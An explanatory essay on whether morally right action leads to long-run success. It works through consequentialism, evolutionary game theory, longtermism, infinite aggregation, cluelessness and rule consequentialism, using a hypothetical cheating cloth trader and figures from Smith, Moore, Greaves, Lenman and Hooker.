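# Does right action succeed in the long run? Consequentialism grounded in long-run success

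## What the claim says, and three meanings of success

Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on consequences, either those of the act itself or those of something related to it, such as the rule it follows or the motive behind it. Its best-known form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, for whom the consequences that matter are happiness and suffering. A much older and less precise belief is that decent conduct eventually succeeds and that cheats and tyrants eventually fail. Philosophers have developed two different positions from this belief. Some hold that an act is right because it leads to success in the long run. Others hold only that right action, whatever makes it right, reliably leads to good results over time.

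A trader travels from town to town selling cloth. She can keep every contract she makes, or she can make extra money by cheating one customer in each town and leaving before anyone unrolls the cloth. There are many towns, and news travels slowly between them. A friend tells her that cheating will not pay in the long run. What could the friend mean?

The claim may simply mean that she will lose money. Adam Smith gave the classic reason in his Glasgow lectures of the 1760s (online as AdamSmithWorks' *Part II*). A dealer who makes perhaps twenty contracts a day would lose more by appearing to be a cheat than he could gain by cheating his neighbours. Smith thought this explained why the Dutch, who traded most, kept their word better than the English, and the English better than the Scots. But by the same reasoning, he said, people who seldom deal with one another are "somewhat disposed to cheat",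 because they gain more from one smart trick than they lose from the damage to their reputation. Nations sign treaties with each other only two or three times a century, and Smith thought France's reputation for bad faith had never hurt it.

Smith observed this without giving figures, but the mechanism is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a kept contract brings the trader 3 and a broken one brings 5. If she stays in one town and makes twenty contracts a day, honesty earns her 60 a day, while cheating earns 5 once and then nothing, because nobody will deal with her again. If instead she makes one contract in each of twenty towns, honesty earns 60 and cheating earns 100, because she deals with each customer only once. So if the friend is talking about the trader's income, the friend may be wrong.

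The friend could instead mean that the trader's life as a whole will go badly however much she earns, that the towns will all be poorer once nobody trusts a travelling trader, or that her way of trading will die out. In each case, the friend may be making a forecast about cheating or explaining what is wrong with it.

### A forecast or a definition

The defining claim is that being right *consists in* leading to long-run success. The reliability claim is that acting properly, however one defines that, usually brings good results in the long run.

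G. E. Moore gave a very strong version of the defining claim in Chapter V of *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he wrote that "right" can mean nothing but "cause of a good result". He argued that to call an act our duty is to say that it has a value no other act open to us has. The act cannot be the only good thing in the world, because then every duty would be the only good thing, which is a contradiction. It cannot be the best thing in the world for the same reason. So calling it our duty must mean that the world as a whole will be better if we do it than if we do anything else. On this view, when the trader says "I must keep this contract", she is making a forecast about the total good in the universe, whether she knows it or not.

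The first step is doubtful. Someone who thinks she must keep the contract because she *agreed* to it will not accept that calling this a duty is a claim about comparative value. But the defining claim can survive without that step, because it need not be about what words mean. Being H2O is what makes something water, even though people talked about water for millennia without meaning "H2O" by it.

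The philosopher Roderick Long gives the clearest statement of the reliability claim. In *Why Does Justice Have Good Consequences?* (2002), he holds that a policy of respecting people's rights will ordinarily promote, or at least not much damage, the well-being of those whose rights it protects, those who respect them, and third parties. He does not claim that this always happens (Socrates was killed for refusing to act unjustly). He also denies that good consequences are what make conduct just, which leaves him with the puzzle of why justice and good consequences should go together.

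Long borrows a distinction from the early natural-law theorists between a reliable sign of a thing and what makes it that thing. Anyone can identify sandalwood by its smell, but what makes it sandalwood is presumably its chemistry. On the reliability claim, good long-run results are like the smell, a sign that an action is right, whereas on the defining claim they are like the chemistry and make the action right.

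One way to find out which claim someone holds is to ask what would follow if honest trading turned out, in the long run, to have left everyone worse off. On the defining claim, honest trading was wrong. On the reliability claim alone, a prediction has failed, but honest trading may still have been right. People rarely answer this cleanly. As Long points out, most opponents of consequentialism would be badly shaken to learn that their principles led to disaster, and this need not make them hypocrites. They may treat good results as a sign that a principle is right, much as the smell of sandalwood is a sign that a log is sandalwood, so disaster would make them doubt the principle.

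A person can hold either claim without the other. Long holds the reliability claim and rejects the defining one. Someone who accepts the defining claim can also doubt the reliability claim. If "right" means "leads to success", then "right acts lead to success" is true by definition. The reliability claim is a real forecast only when "acting properly" has some independent description, such as keeping contracts, and someone who accepts the defining claim can still think that keeping contracts often turns out badly. Also, on Moore's version the right act is only the best available, so if every option open to the trader leads to ruin, the right one does too, though the ruin is slightly less severe.

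Evidence therefore bears very differently on the two claims. If a historian showed that cheating empires always collapse, that would strongly support the reliability claim but give almost no support to the defining one.

### Welfare, flourishing and persistence

Both claims contain the word "success", and the people who make them mean at least three things by it.

Success as welfare is how well the lives of everyone affected go, added up over time. This is what utilitarians have in mind. The total includes both the trader's gain and each customer's loss.

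Success as flourishing is how well the life of the person who acts goes as a whole. It covers more than money or pleasure. Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle include having a good character and living in a way one can respect. Long thinks justice is part of such a life as a chord is part of the Moonlight Sonata, and nobody could sensibly wish to play the sonata without playing the notes. If that is correct, the cheating trader has already failed on the day she cheats. No counterexample can then refute the friend's warning, but the warning is no longer a forecast.

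Success as persistence is the survival and spread of a practice, lineage, group or way of acting. *persistence ethics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contains a blunt version: if apparently ethical behaviour drives those who practise it to extinction, it was not really ethical, because it hands the stage to other behaviour. (The writer finds this repugnant, and suspects that it is half right and half wrong.)

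The definition of consequentialism doesn't specify which of these kinds of success matters, so each needs its own defence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists spreading happiness, creating as much freedom as possible and promoting the survival of our species as examples, and anyone who thinks that one of these is the whole point of morality is a consequentialist. The entry also describes an egoistic version, on which the right act is the one with the best consequences for the person who does it. The bare definition even includes a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*.

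An action can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another, as the trader example shows. Suppose that traders now deal with each other and that either can cheat, the seller by giving short measure or the buyer by paying in bad coin. Two honest traders gain 3 each. When a cheat meets an honest trader, the cheat gains 5 and the honest trader gains 0. Two cheats gain 1 each. Game theorists call a situation with payoffs ranked in this order a prisoner's dilemma.

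Explaining what spreads requires two terms from evolutionary game theory, the branch of mathematics that tracks how ways of behaving become more or less common in a population. A strategy is a fixed way of responding to situations, which others can copy or inherit. *A very short intro to evolutionary game theory*, a teaching page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, notes that players need not be rational, so long as they pass their strategies on. Fitness is the average rate at which a strategy or lineage leaves copies of itself. In the simple model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), players meet at random, and a strategy's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the population's average fitness.

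Let earnings stand for fitness, and start with one cheat in every ten traders. An honest trader earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average. A cheat earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. The average over everybody is 2.89, so the cheats' share rises from 10% to 0.1 × 4.6 ÷ 2.89, or about 16%. Repeating the sum gives this:

| Generation | Share of cheats | Honest trader earns | Cheat earns | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
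| 0 | 10% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 4 | 52% | 1.44 | 2.92 | 2.21 |
| 8 | 99% | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.02 |

By the fourth generation a cheat earns less than the 3 that every trader earned before there were any cheats, and by the eighth it earns about a third of that. Cheating keeps spreading because cheats earn more than honest traders in every generation. Fitness depends on doing better than one's neighbours, so a strategy can spread while welfare, or how well everyone is doing, falls. Universal cheating is also evolutionarily stable, meaning that once it is common no rare alternative can displace it. A lone honest newcomer earns 0 among cheats, who earn 1 from each other.

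So cheating succeeds in this model if success means persistence but not if it means welfare, and later cheats live worse than their honest predecessors did. Nobody in the model remembers who cheated or chooses whom to deal with. It is a separate question whether parasitic strategies, which spread by drawing on what others produce and leave them worse off, still win once people can do these things.

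The reverse can also happen. An honest trader may enrich every town she visits and live well, but die without an apprentice, so that her way of trading dies with her. Or a single cheat may frighten twenty towns into buying public scales, which protect their customers for generations. The cheating then raises welfare, whatever it does to the cheat's own life.

### The consequentialist's vocabulary

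Was the cheat who caused the public scales acting rightly? Consequentialists disagree, and most of their technical terms mark a place where they do.

Act consequentialists judge each act by its own results. Brad Hooker's *Rule Consequentialism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) gives the formula that an act is wrong if and only if it results in less good than some available alternative would have. Rule consequentialists judge rules by their results and acts by the rules. On their view, cheating is wrong if the rules with the best consequences forbid it, even in the rare case where it would do good. The difference is clearest when one person's conduct has little effect by itself. For example, a single broken contract hardly reduces trust across a region, but a general practice of breaking contracts would destroy it.

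Consequentialists also disagree about whether an act's actual or expected consequences make it right. Suppose the trader sells seed, and gains 2 each time she mixes in some that is old. Nine times in ten the farmer loses nothing, and one time in ten the crop fails and the farmer loses 30. The farmer's average loss is 3, so the expected result of mixing is worse than honesty by 1, and by that standard she acts wrongly every time. If only actual consequences count, she acts rightly nine times in ten but cannot tell beforehand which times those will be. David Cummiskey, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), reports that most consequentialists look to what the person could know and foresee. Those who judge by actual consequences usually add that people can do wrong without deserving blame for it.

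Consequentialists do not generally want the trader to make these calculations herself. They separate the criterion that makes an act right from the method a person should use when deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best way to choose one may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it. Hooker gives four reasons for not calculating case by case. People often lack the information, getting it can take more effort than the decision justifies, and they make mistakes, especially in their own favour. Fourth, nobody could trust a trader known to break her word whenever she had convinced herself it was for the best, though philosophers dispute how far trust would break down. Indirect consequentialism is the view that people should therefore follow rules or dispositions chosen for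 their good consequences, without calculating case by case. Many of its defenders still judge the rightness of each act by that act's own results, so they are act consequentialists about the criterion and close to rule consequentialists about the method.

Finally, success depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead one counts. "Long run" has no natural length. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that "in the long run no result remains", since people die and planets evaporate. Cheating may benefit the trader over a month, leave the trader much worse off over twenty years, and have effects over a thousand years that nobody can even guess at. (Philosophers use the term *cluelessness* for being unable to tell which of two acts has the better consequences over all time.) One can also draw the line by cause rather than by date. Suppose the trader ruins a customer, who then takes to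 highway robbery. Consequentialists have traditionally counted the robberies among the results of the cheating. An alternative that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls proximate consequentialism excludes them, because the customer freely chose to rob. That makes moral judgement much easier, but it also leaves out most of the long run.

### Five views and three questions

With these terms in hand, the main positions are short enough to state in a line each.

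- The right act is the one with the best consequences over all time, so the trader should cheat if the whole future would be better for it.
- Fixed rules such as "keep your contracts" bring the best results in the long run, and she should follow them even when cheating looks better.
- Justice pays the just person: the cheat ends up with the worse life, even if nobody ever catches her.
- What lasts is right, and if honest trading outlives cheating, its rightness consists in that.
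- Rightness does not depend on success at all, although honest dealing may well bring it.

Three questions divide the people who hold these views. Biologists and game theorists have studied whether parasitic strategies lose in the end or can live off honest traders indefinitely. Economic historians have asked whether unjust institutions failed, and if so, whether injustice was the cause. The third question, which nobody can settle from a model or an archive, is why it should matter to a trader who cheated, or to the people she cheated, if cheating did lose out after three hundred years.

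## The view that the right act has the best consequences over all time

The first of these views puts no time limit on the consequences that matter, so a gain counts the same whether it comes tomorrow or in ten thousand years.

Henry Sidgwick gave a reason to count consequences over all time in *The Methods of Ethics* (first published 1874). He argued that the time at which people live does not affect how much their happiness is worth, so a utilitarian must care as much about posterity as about contemporaries, except that effects on posterity are less certain. G. E. Moore made duty depend by definition on the whole future. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, the chapter where he equated "right" with "cause of a good result", he wrote that to show an act is a duty, we must know everything that it and every alternative will affect "throughout an infinite future". He accepted that the maxim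 "let justice be done though the heavens fall" therefore holds only if the universe gains more from the justice than it loses from the falling heavens.

Present-day longtermists add that most of the consequences lie in the far future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends two theses. The first is that, in the most important decisions people now face, effects on the far future matter most in making one option better than another. The second is that, in those decisions, people ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future.

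The first thesis rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose ten billion people live in each century and humanity runs a 1% risk of dying out in each. Humanity would then last a hundred centuries on average, so about a trillion people would be still to come. An act that cut this century's risk from 1% to 0.99% would add 100 million lives to the expected total, a hundred times as many as an act that saved a million people alive now.

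A consequentialist can infer the thesis about duty directly from the thesis about value. Non-consequentialists need an extra premise, such as Greaves and MacAskill's suggestion that ordinary moral constraints and personal prerogatives weigh comparatively little when the stakes are high enough. Mogensen rejects this premise in *Staking Our Future*. He also points out that acts which shape the far future change who will exist in it, so it is hard to say whom a neglectful generation would have wronged.

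### Actual results and expected results

If an act's actual results make it right, then right action leads to the best available results by definition. If expected results make it right, then right action leads to the best results only on average. For the seed seller, the expected result of honesty is better by 1 than that of mixing in old seed, but honesty has a 90% chance of turning out worse on any single sale. That chance falls to 35% over ten sales, 12% over a hundred, and well below one in a thousand over a thousand. So the reliability claim holds for her trade as a whole but not for most of her sales. It is much less reassuring for somebody who faces one enormous decision, such as whether to start a war.

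Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, argues for judging acts by their expected results because a criterion of right should apply to people when they choose. He means the results it would be rational to expect, so a careless trader cannot excuse herself by saying she never thought about crop failure.

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, raises a further objection to the version that counts actual results, and he thinks it is fatal. Only the act a person performs has consequences, so comparing it with the alternatives requires saying what *would* have happened. Suppose a man helps an old lady across the street when he could have gone to the pub, and somebody tosses a coin later that evening. Hájek finds it laughable to say definitely how the coin would have landed if the man had gone to the pub, since it might have landed either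 way. Which children people conceive depends on chances like this one, and so does everything those children do. He concludes that there is no truth about how the rest of history would have gone, and hence none about whether helping was better.

In his view, determinism doesn't solve the problem with this comparison. "If he had gone to the pub" leaves open the exact millisecond of his arrival, and a difference of one millisecond might lead to a very different century. Nobody could choose the millisecond, even if God announced which was best. Some philosophers believe that for every act not taken there is a complete and true account of what would have followed, though no one can know it. Judging acts by their actual results over all time requires this belief, or something close to it.

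### Adding up an endless future

Moore's "infinite future" also creates a problem for adding up welfare. One act might lead to yearly welfare of 2, 1, 1, 1, … and another to 1, 1, 1, 1, …. The first is better in the first year and worse in none, but both totals are infinite, and neither infinity is larger than the other. If the right act is the one with the greatest total, both acts are right, and so is an act that ruins everybody for a century, provided that endless good years follow.

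Even if the future will probably end, a one-in-a-million chance that it is endless and good makes the expected total infinite. Economists often keep the sum finite by giving later years less weight, which violates Sidgwick's principle.

In 1965 the economists Christian von Weizsäcker and Hiroshi Atsumi proposed comparing running totals, the idea behind the overtaking criterion. One future is at least as good as another if, from some year on, its running total never falls below the other's, and it is better if the reverse is not also true. A future with yearly values 2, 1, 1, 1, … has running totals 2, 3, 4, 5, …, while one with yearly values 1, 1, 1, 1, … has running totals 1, 2, 3, 4, …. The first stays ahead by 1 for ever, so the criterion correctly ranks it as better.

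Now compare 1, 0, 1, 0, … with 0, 1, 0, 1, ….

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running total of 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Running total of 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The first future never falls behind and leads in every odd year, so the criterion ranks it higher. But suppose one counts the years in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, and so on. The first list becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, … and the second becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so the criterion now ranks the second future higher, although the welfare in each year is unchanged. (A stricter form of the criterion, which requires a lead in every late year, ranks neither future above the other.) One could insist on the natural order of years, but infinitely many people who live at the same time have no natural order, so it is less clear what to do about them. And if it doesn't matter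 when people live, it is odd that the order of dates should settle which future is better.

The criterion also leaves some pairs unranked. For example, it doesn't rank 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … against 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, because the sequence with the higher running total changes every year, forever.

Two demands on any better rule look hard to give up. The first is that if one future is better than another in some year and worse in none, it is better overall. The second is that swapping the welfare of two years makes no difference, which is a minimal way of treating all times alike. We can't extend the second demand to rearrangements of infinitely many years, because it would then contradict the first. For example, the lists 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … both contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other, but the second list is better in year 2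 and worse in none.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings meeting both demands exist if swaps involve only finitely many years. But Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that giving each future a numerical score cannot produce such a ranking. They number all the fractions between 0 and 1 as first, second, third and so on. For any cut-off between 0 and 1, they build a future that has welfare 1 in year *n* if the *n*th fraction lies below the cut-off, and 0 otherwise. They then improve this future by turning a single 0 into a 1. The scores of the original and improved futures would be the two ends of an interval.

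Raising the cut-off gives infinitely many more years a 1. Since swapping years makes no difference, the single improvement to the old future can be moved to one of those years. The new plain future is therefore better than the old improved one, and the new interval lies wholly above the old one. So no two cut-offs have overlapping intervals, and each interval contains a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more cut-offs between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the scores cannot exist.

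William Zame in 2007 and Luc Lauwers in 2010 showed that the rankings Svensson proved to exist can't be proved to exist without some form of the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assert that certain sets exist without constructing them. That is why nobody has written one of these rankings down. A consequentialist who treats all times alike therefore can't have a usable rule that ranks every pair of futures. The smallest concession is to allow gaps in the ranking and say that either act is permissible when neither future is better, though this concedes more if the gaps are common.

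### Effects that do not fade

Moore knew that he needed an assumption about the far future. People can forecast the effects of their acts for a few centuries at most, and if later effects could easily reverse the balance, a forecast would give no reason to choose one act over another. Moore suggested that an act's effects fade from marked differences nearby to trifling ones over a wide area, so that in most cases "it will be all the same a hundred years hence". He did not claim to have proved this, and he admitted that without a proof nobody could call an act even probably right. He also concluded that people can know only which kinds of act are generally better, and he went on to defend fixed rules on that basis. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian writing seventy years later, compared distant effects to the furthest ripples on a pond.

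Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that an act's effects grow over time. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road slightly delays them both, and they then slightly delay other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child and its descendants do is then among the consequences of helping. These consequences are not trivial, and they affect more people with each generation.

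An act's unforeseen good and bad effects only partly cancel out. Suppose each effect is independently worth plus or minus 1, with even chances. After 100 effects the total is about 8 away from zero on average. After 10,000 it is about 80 away, and after a million about 800, because the typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. Greaves concludes that nobody can ever be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

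If the future is endless, even someone who knew all of it might find neither act better than the other. A random walk of this kind crosses zero infinitely often with probability 1, whatever head start one side has. If the difference between the running totals of two futures follows such a walk, each total overtakes the other infinitely often, and the overtaking criterion ranks neither future above the other. Judged by actual results, helping the old lady would then be no better than leaving her at the kerb.

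James Lenman objects to this view in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). In his example, a bandit in what is now southern Germany, about a century before Christ, has killed everyone in a village except one pregnant woman. He spares her on a compassionate whim, and she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Neither the bandit nor anyone since could know whether sparing her was wrong by its actual consequences, even given Hitler's crimes, because killing her might have led by another line of descent to a worse tyrant.

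MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* sets out the argument in steps. Many morally important acts change who will exist, and so have enormous effects that nobody can trace. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, it is therefore almost impossible to know whether such acts are right. Starting the Holocaust was such an act, so a consequentialist should say that it is almost impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly. But everybody knows that he did, so consequentialism is false.

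### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the bandit's mercy may not have caused the Holocaust, which might have happened without Hitler. This answers only one example, because children and grandchildren exist as a result of what the bandit did whether or not one of them became a dictator. Another reply is that an act's consequences may stop where another person freely chooses to do wrong, as the proximate consequentialists of the last section hold. The MIT notes mention a problem with this reply. The reasons for relieving a famine seem equally strong whether a drought or a corrupt government caused it, and consequentialists normally want to say so.

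The main reply is to judge acts by expected results. In *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, Norcross (1990) imagines a dictator who lets a visitor decide whether a prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. A coin toss that the visitor cannot see determines whether a second prisoner, Jones, shares Smith's fate (heads) or meets the opposite one (tails). If the visitor chooses life for Smith, 1.5 people survive on average, and if the visitor chooses death, 0.5 do. With a third prisoner who has his own coin, the averages are 2 and 1, although there is now a one in four chance that sparing Smith leaves one fewer person alive. Norcross then adds seven million prisoners and holds that the choice is just as clear. The chance that sparing Smith leads to the better total falls to about 50.015%, but the expected gain is still one life, and Smith's life is worth no less when so many others are at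 stake.

Elgin's *The Unreliability of Foreseeable Consequences* (2015) uses similar mathematics to argue that acting on foreseeable consequences is barely more reliable than acting at random. Suppose one act is 10 units better than another in its foreseeable effects, and each act also has 1,000 unforeseen effects that are equally likely to be good or bad. The other act then has a more than 40% chance of being better overall. With a million unforeseen effects, the chance is 49.7%.

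Elgin's result and Norcross's are consistent. If the right act is the one with the best actual results, Elgin's result implies that people who try to do right will succeed only slightly more than half the time. If it is the one with the best expected results, the act with the 10-unit lead is right, and someone who always takes such leads will come out ahead eventually. After a hundred choices like Elgin's, with 1,000 unforeseen effects on each side, the chance of being worse off is about one in eighty. If every act has a million unforeseen effects, it takes about 100,000 choices to make that chance as small. A society makes that many quickly, but few individuals do. This long-run success is likely only if the unforeseen effects of different choices are independent and do not tend to favor either act.

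Greaves argues that the unforeseeable effects do not favor either act, because every story about them has a mirror image. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might not helping her, by an equally plausible story. The two possibilities therefore deserve equal probability and cancel out when we compare the acts. If the expected difference between the acts is exactly zero in each later year, the running totals of expected welfare always differ by the value of one safe crossing, so the gap between them does not follow the endless random walk.

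Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf where each cover is a single colour. If the possibilities are red and not-red, red seems to deserve a probability of a half, but if they are red, blue, green and yellow, it seems to deserve a quarter. Greaves accepts this, but replies that some restricted form of the principle must be true, since medical researchers rely on one whenever they begin a trial without favouring any result. She admits that nobody knows exactly how to state the restriction. In a forum post that borrows Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a defender of consequentialism argues that even this concedes too much to Lenman. On this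 view, saving a child is a reason to act, nobody has offered a reason against it, and we need no principle of probability to see that the reason to act is stronger.

Greaves thinks that appealing to expected results handles the cases she calls *simple* cluelessness, in which every possible distant effect of one act is matched by an equally likely effect of the other. The appeal does not work in cases of *complex* cluelessness, where there are real reasons to think that one act's distant effects will tend to be better, real reasons to think the other's will, and no clear way to weigh them.

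Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators rank it near the top just for the deaths of young children it prevents. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because they grow up and have children of their own, and because parents have different numbers of children when fewer die. These effects may be larger than the benefit to the children saved. Some serious people argue that a larger population would be good, and others argue that it would be bad. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that governments feel less pressure to provide clinics when foreigners pay for them. These arguments aren't balanced by matching arguments in the other direction, since nobody thinks that *withholding* bednets will increase the population by the same route.

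The cloth trader's cheating has effects of this sort too. If she cheats twenty towns, they may come to distrust strangers. That would slow trade and make people poorer, but it might also slow the spread of plague, which travels with merchants. It is very hard to say which effect would matter more over five hundred years, and we can't assume that they cancel out.

Suppose a donation does 1 unit of direct good, and its effect on population is worth either plus 4 or minus 4. If the chance that the effect is good is 70%, the expected total is 2.6. If the chance is 30%, it is minus 0.6. The donation is worth making only if the chance is above 37.5%. Someone who can say only that the chance is between 30% and 70% has no single expected value to go by, and Greaves sets out several rules for such a person. A liberal rule permits any act unless an alternative has a higher expected value at every probability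 in the range, so both giving and not giving are permissible. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative has a higher expected value at any probability in the range, so neither is permissible. On a third rule, it is indeterminate whether giving is permissible. A sceptic would tell the donor to act on a best guess. Greaves allows that the sceptic may be right, but thinks this fails to explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

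*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Everyday cases that start out simple might become complex. For example, helping strangers may encourage others to do the same, and once an act has a tendency like that, its distant effects lean one way or the other.

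### How far ahead people can see

Complex cluelessness would shrink if people could forecast whether an act's distant effects would probably be good or bad overall. The evidence on such forecasting covers decades at most. In 2023, Philip Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would move. So specialists can forecast better than generalists up to 25 years ahead on some subjects, at least those that change slowly.

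In a 2022 forecasting tournament, subject experts put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at about 6%, while generalists with excellent forecasting records put it at about 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2025 that the two groups had been about equally accurate on the short-range questions that had come due. Their record therefore doesn't show which estimate for 2100 to trust, and by longtermist calculations a sixfold difference in risk makes a large difference to what is worth doing.

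Claims about effects more than a century away rest on arguments, because nobody has scored forecasts that far ahead. Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* argues that nobody can be justified in expecting a present act to have more than a negligible good effect on a future of a billion years or more. One of his reasons is that probabilities compound. If an effect has a 99% chance of lasting through each century, it has a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years and practically no chance of lasting a million.

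Longtermists look for exceptions, so Greaves and MacAskill concentrate on persistent states, conditions that the world tends to stay in once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example because it is permanent. Preventing extinction has a less lasting effect, because the survivors face the same danger in the next century. At a constant risk of 1% per century, the benefit is spread over roughly the next ten thousand years. That is far less than a billion years, but it still comes to a trillion lives. To call the act that protects those lives right, one has to judge that they would be good on balance and that their effects on everything else would not outweigh this. The mirror-image argument does not help with that judgement, because the possible consequences of saving humanity do not mirror those of letting it die.

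## The view that fixed rules bring the best results in the long run

Someone who cannot tell which act will turn out best may still know which kinds of act usually turn out well. Nobody can trace the effects of one kept contract through the next century, but a traveller can compare towns where people keep their contracts with towns where they don't. Such comparisons help only with effects that people can observe, because the far-future effects of a practice are as hard to foresee as those of a single act. Many consequentialists have concluded that the cloth trader should keep her contracts even when breaking one looks better.

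### From Berkeley to Moore

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley, in *Passive Obedience* (1712), assumed that God wants the well-being of all people, in all nations and ages, and asked how people could best bring it about. Each person could do whatever seemed most useful on each occasion, or everybody could keep fixed rules that would secure general well-being if all obeyed them. Berkeley rejected the first method because working out the results of every act is impossible, and even if it were possible, it would take too long. People would also be unable to judge one another, since onlookers cannot see what reasons someone may have had for an act such as perjury. He concluded that people should consider the good of mankind when framing the rules, but should follow only the rules when acting.

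Berkeley allowed no exceptions to prohibitions. He said that positive duties can clash, but a person can always refrain from every forbidden act at once. He thought moral rules should be as rigid as the law of gravity, which God does not suspend even when a prince on whose life a kingdom depends falls off a precipice. He used this view to argue that subjects may never rebel, however cruel their ruler, so the argument can support bad rules as well as good ones.

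Rickless (2016) reports in *The Nature, Grounds, and Limits of Berkeley’s Argument for Passive Obedience* that scholars still disagree about whether Berkeley was a rule-utilitarian. Berkeley wrote that a rule is not a law merely because it serves the public good. In his view, God's will makes it a law, and people discover that God wills it by seeing that it tends to benefit mankind. A consequentialist who leaves God out needs another explanation of why it is wrong to break a useful rule when breaking it does more good.

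Mill gave part of the argument for fixed rules in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that people can rely on what mankind has learned about which acts do good, just as sailors use astronomers' results instead of working them out at sea. He also held that to call an act wrong is to imply that the person who did it ought to be punished for it, whether by the law, other people's opinion or a bad conscience. Brad Hooker's *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* turns this into a test, on which an act is wrong if it is best to punish, or at least blame, more or less any competent adult who does it. A breach of contract that happens to turn out well can still be wrong on this test if it is best to blame people in general for breaches of that sort.

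Moore drew the strictest practical conclusion, that a person should never break a rule that is both generally useful and generally kept. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* he accepted that breaking such a rule will sometimes be the best thing to do, but argued that "we can never know which those cases are". If keeping a rule is best in the great majority of cases, it is probably best in any particular case, and Moore doubted that anybody's judgement that a case is an exception could be reliable enough to outweigh that probability.

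### Errors, bias, trust and precedent

Moore gave no figures, but hypothetical ones can test his comparison. Suppose a trader makes 100 contracts. Breaking any of 95 of them would do 10 units of harm compared with keeping it. Breaking any of the other five would do 10 units of good, because somebody else needs the cloth far more than the customer does. She considers each contract separately and misjudges one in ten of each kind. On average, she breaks 4.5 of the five she should break and 9.5 of the 95 she should keep. This does 45 units of good and 95 of harm, so she does 50 units worse than a trader who keeps every contract.

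| Error rate | Rightly broken | Wrongly broken | Result compared with never breaking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5 | 0 | +50 |
| 2% | 4.9 | 1.9 | +30 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 9.5 | −50 |
| 20% | 4 | 19 | −150 |

The two traders do equally well at an error rate of 5%. When a wrong breach does as much harm as a right one does good, the break-even error rate equals the share of contracts that are exceptions. She therefore has to judge more accurately when exceptions are rarer. If only one contract in a hundred were an exception, a trader who judged 98% of cases correctly would still do worse than one who kept every contract.

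This doesn't yet justify never breaking a contract. The trader could resolve to break one only when the case for it looks overwhelming. If she catches just one of the five exceptions and misreads one ordinary contract in a thousand, she gains 10 units and loses about 1. She does better than a trader who makes no exceptions, so Moore needs the other mechanisms as well.

Bias is one reason to follow fixed rules. Moore observed that people who ask whether to break a rule usually have a strong desire for something that breaking it would bring. Hooker points out that most people believe the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the whole country. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) applies the point to killing. Someone who wants a person dead will easily come to believe that the death would be for the best. It is therefore better if people have a strong disposition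 against killing, which gives way only when they think a killing would do very much more good. Bias also weakens the trader's resolution to wait for an overwhelming case, since a strong desire can make an ordinary case look overwhelming. If she spots every true exception but also mistakes one in ten ordinary contracts for an exception, she gains 50 and loses 95.

Being predictable is also valuable. Customers see only how often the trader breaks her word. If a customer gains 2 from a kept contract and loses 13 from a broken one, dealing with her is worthwhile only while she breaks fewer than 2 contracts in 15, or about 13%. The trader who misjudges one contract in ten breaks 14%, so sensible customers stop buying, and the benefits of the contracts she would have kept are lost too. A trader who never misjudges breaks only 5% and keeps her customers. Hooker, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,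 lists D. H. Hodgson and John Harsanyi among those who thought that trust would break down in a whole society of people who calculate case by case, and Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who thought it would not.

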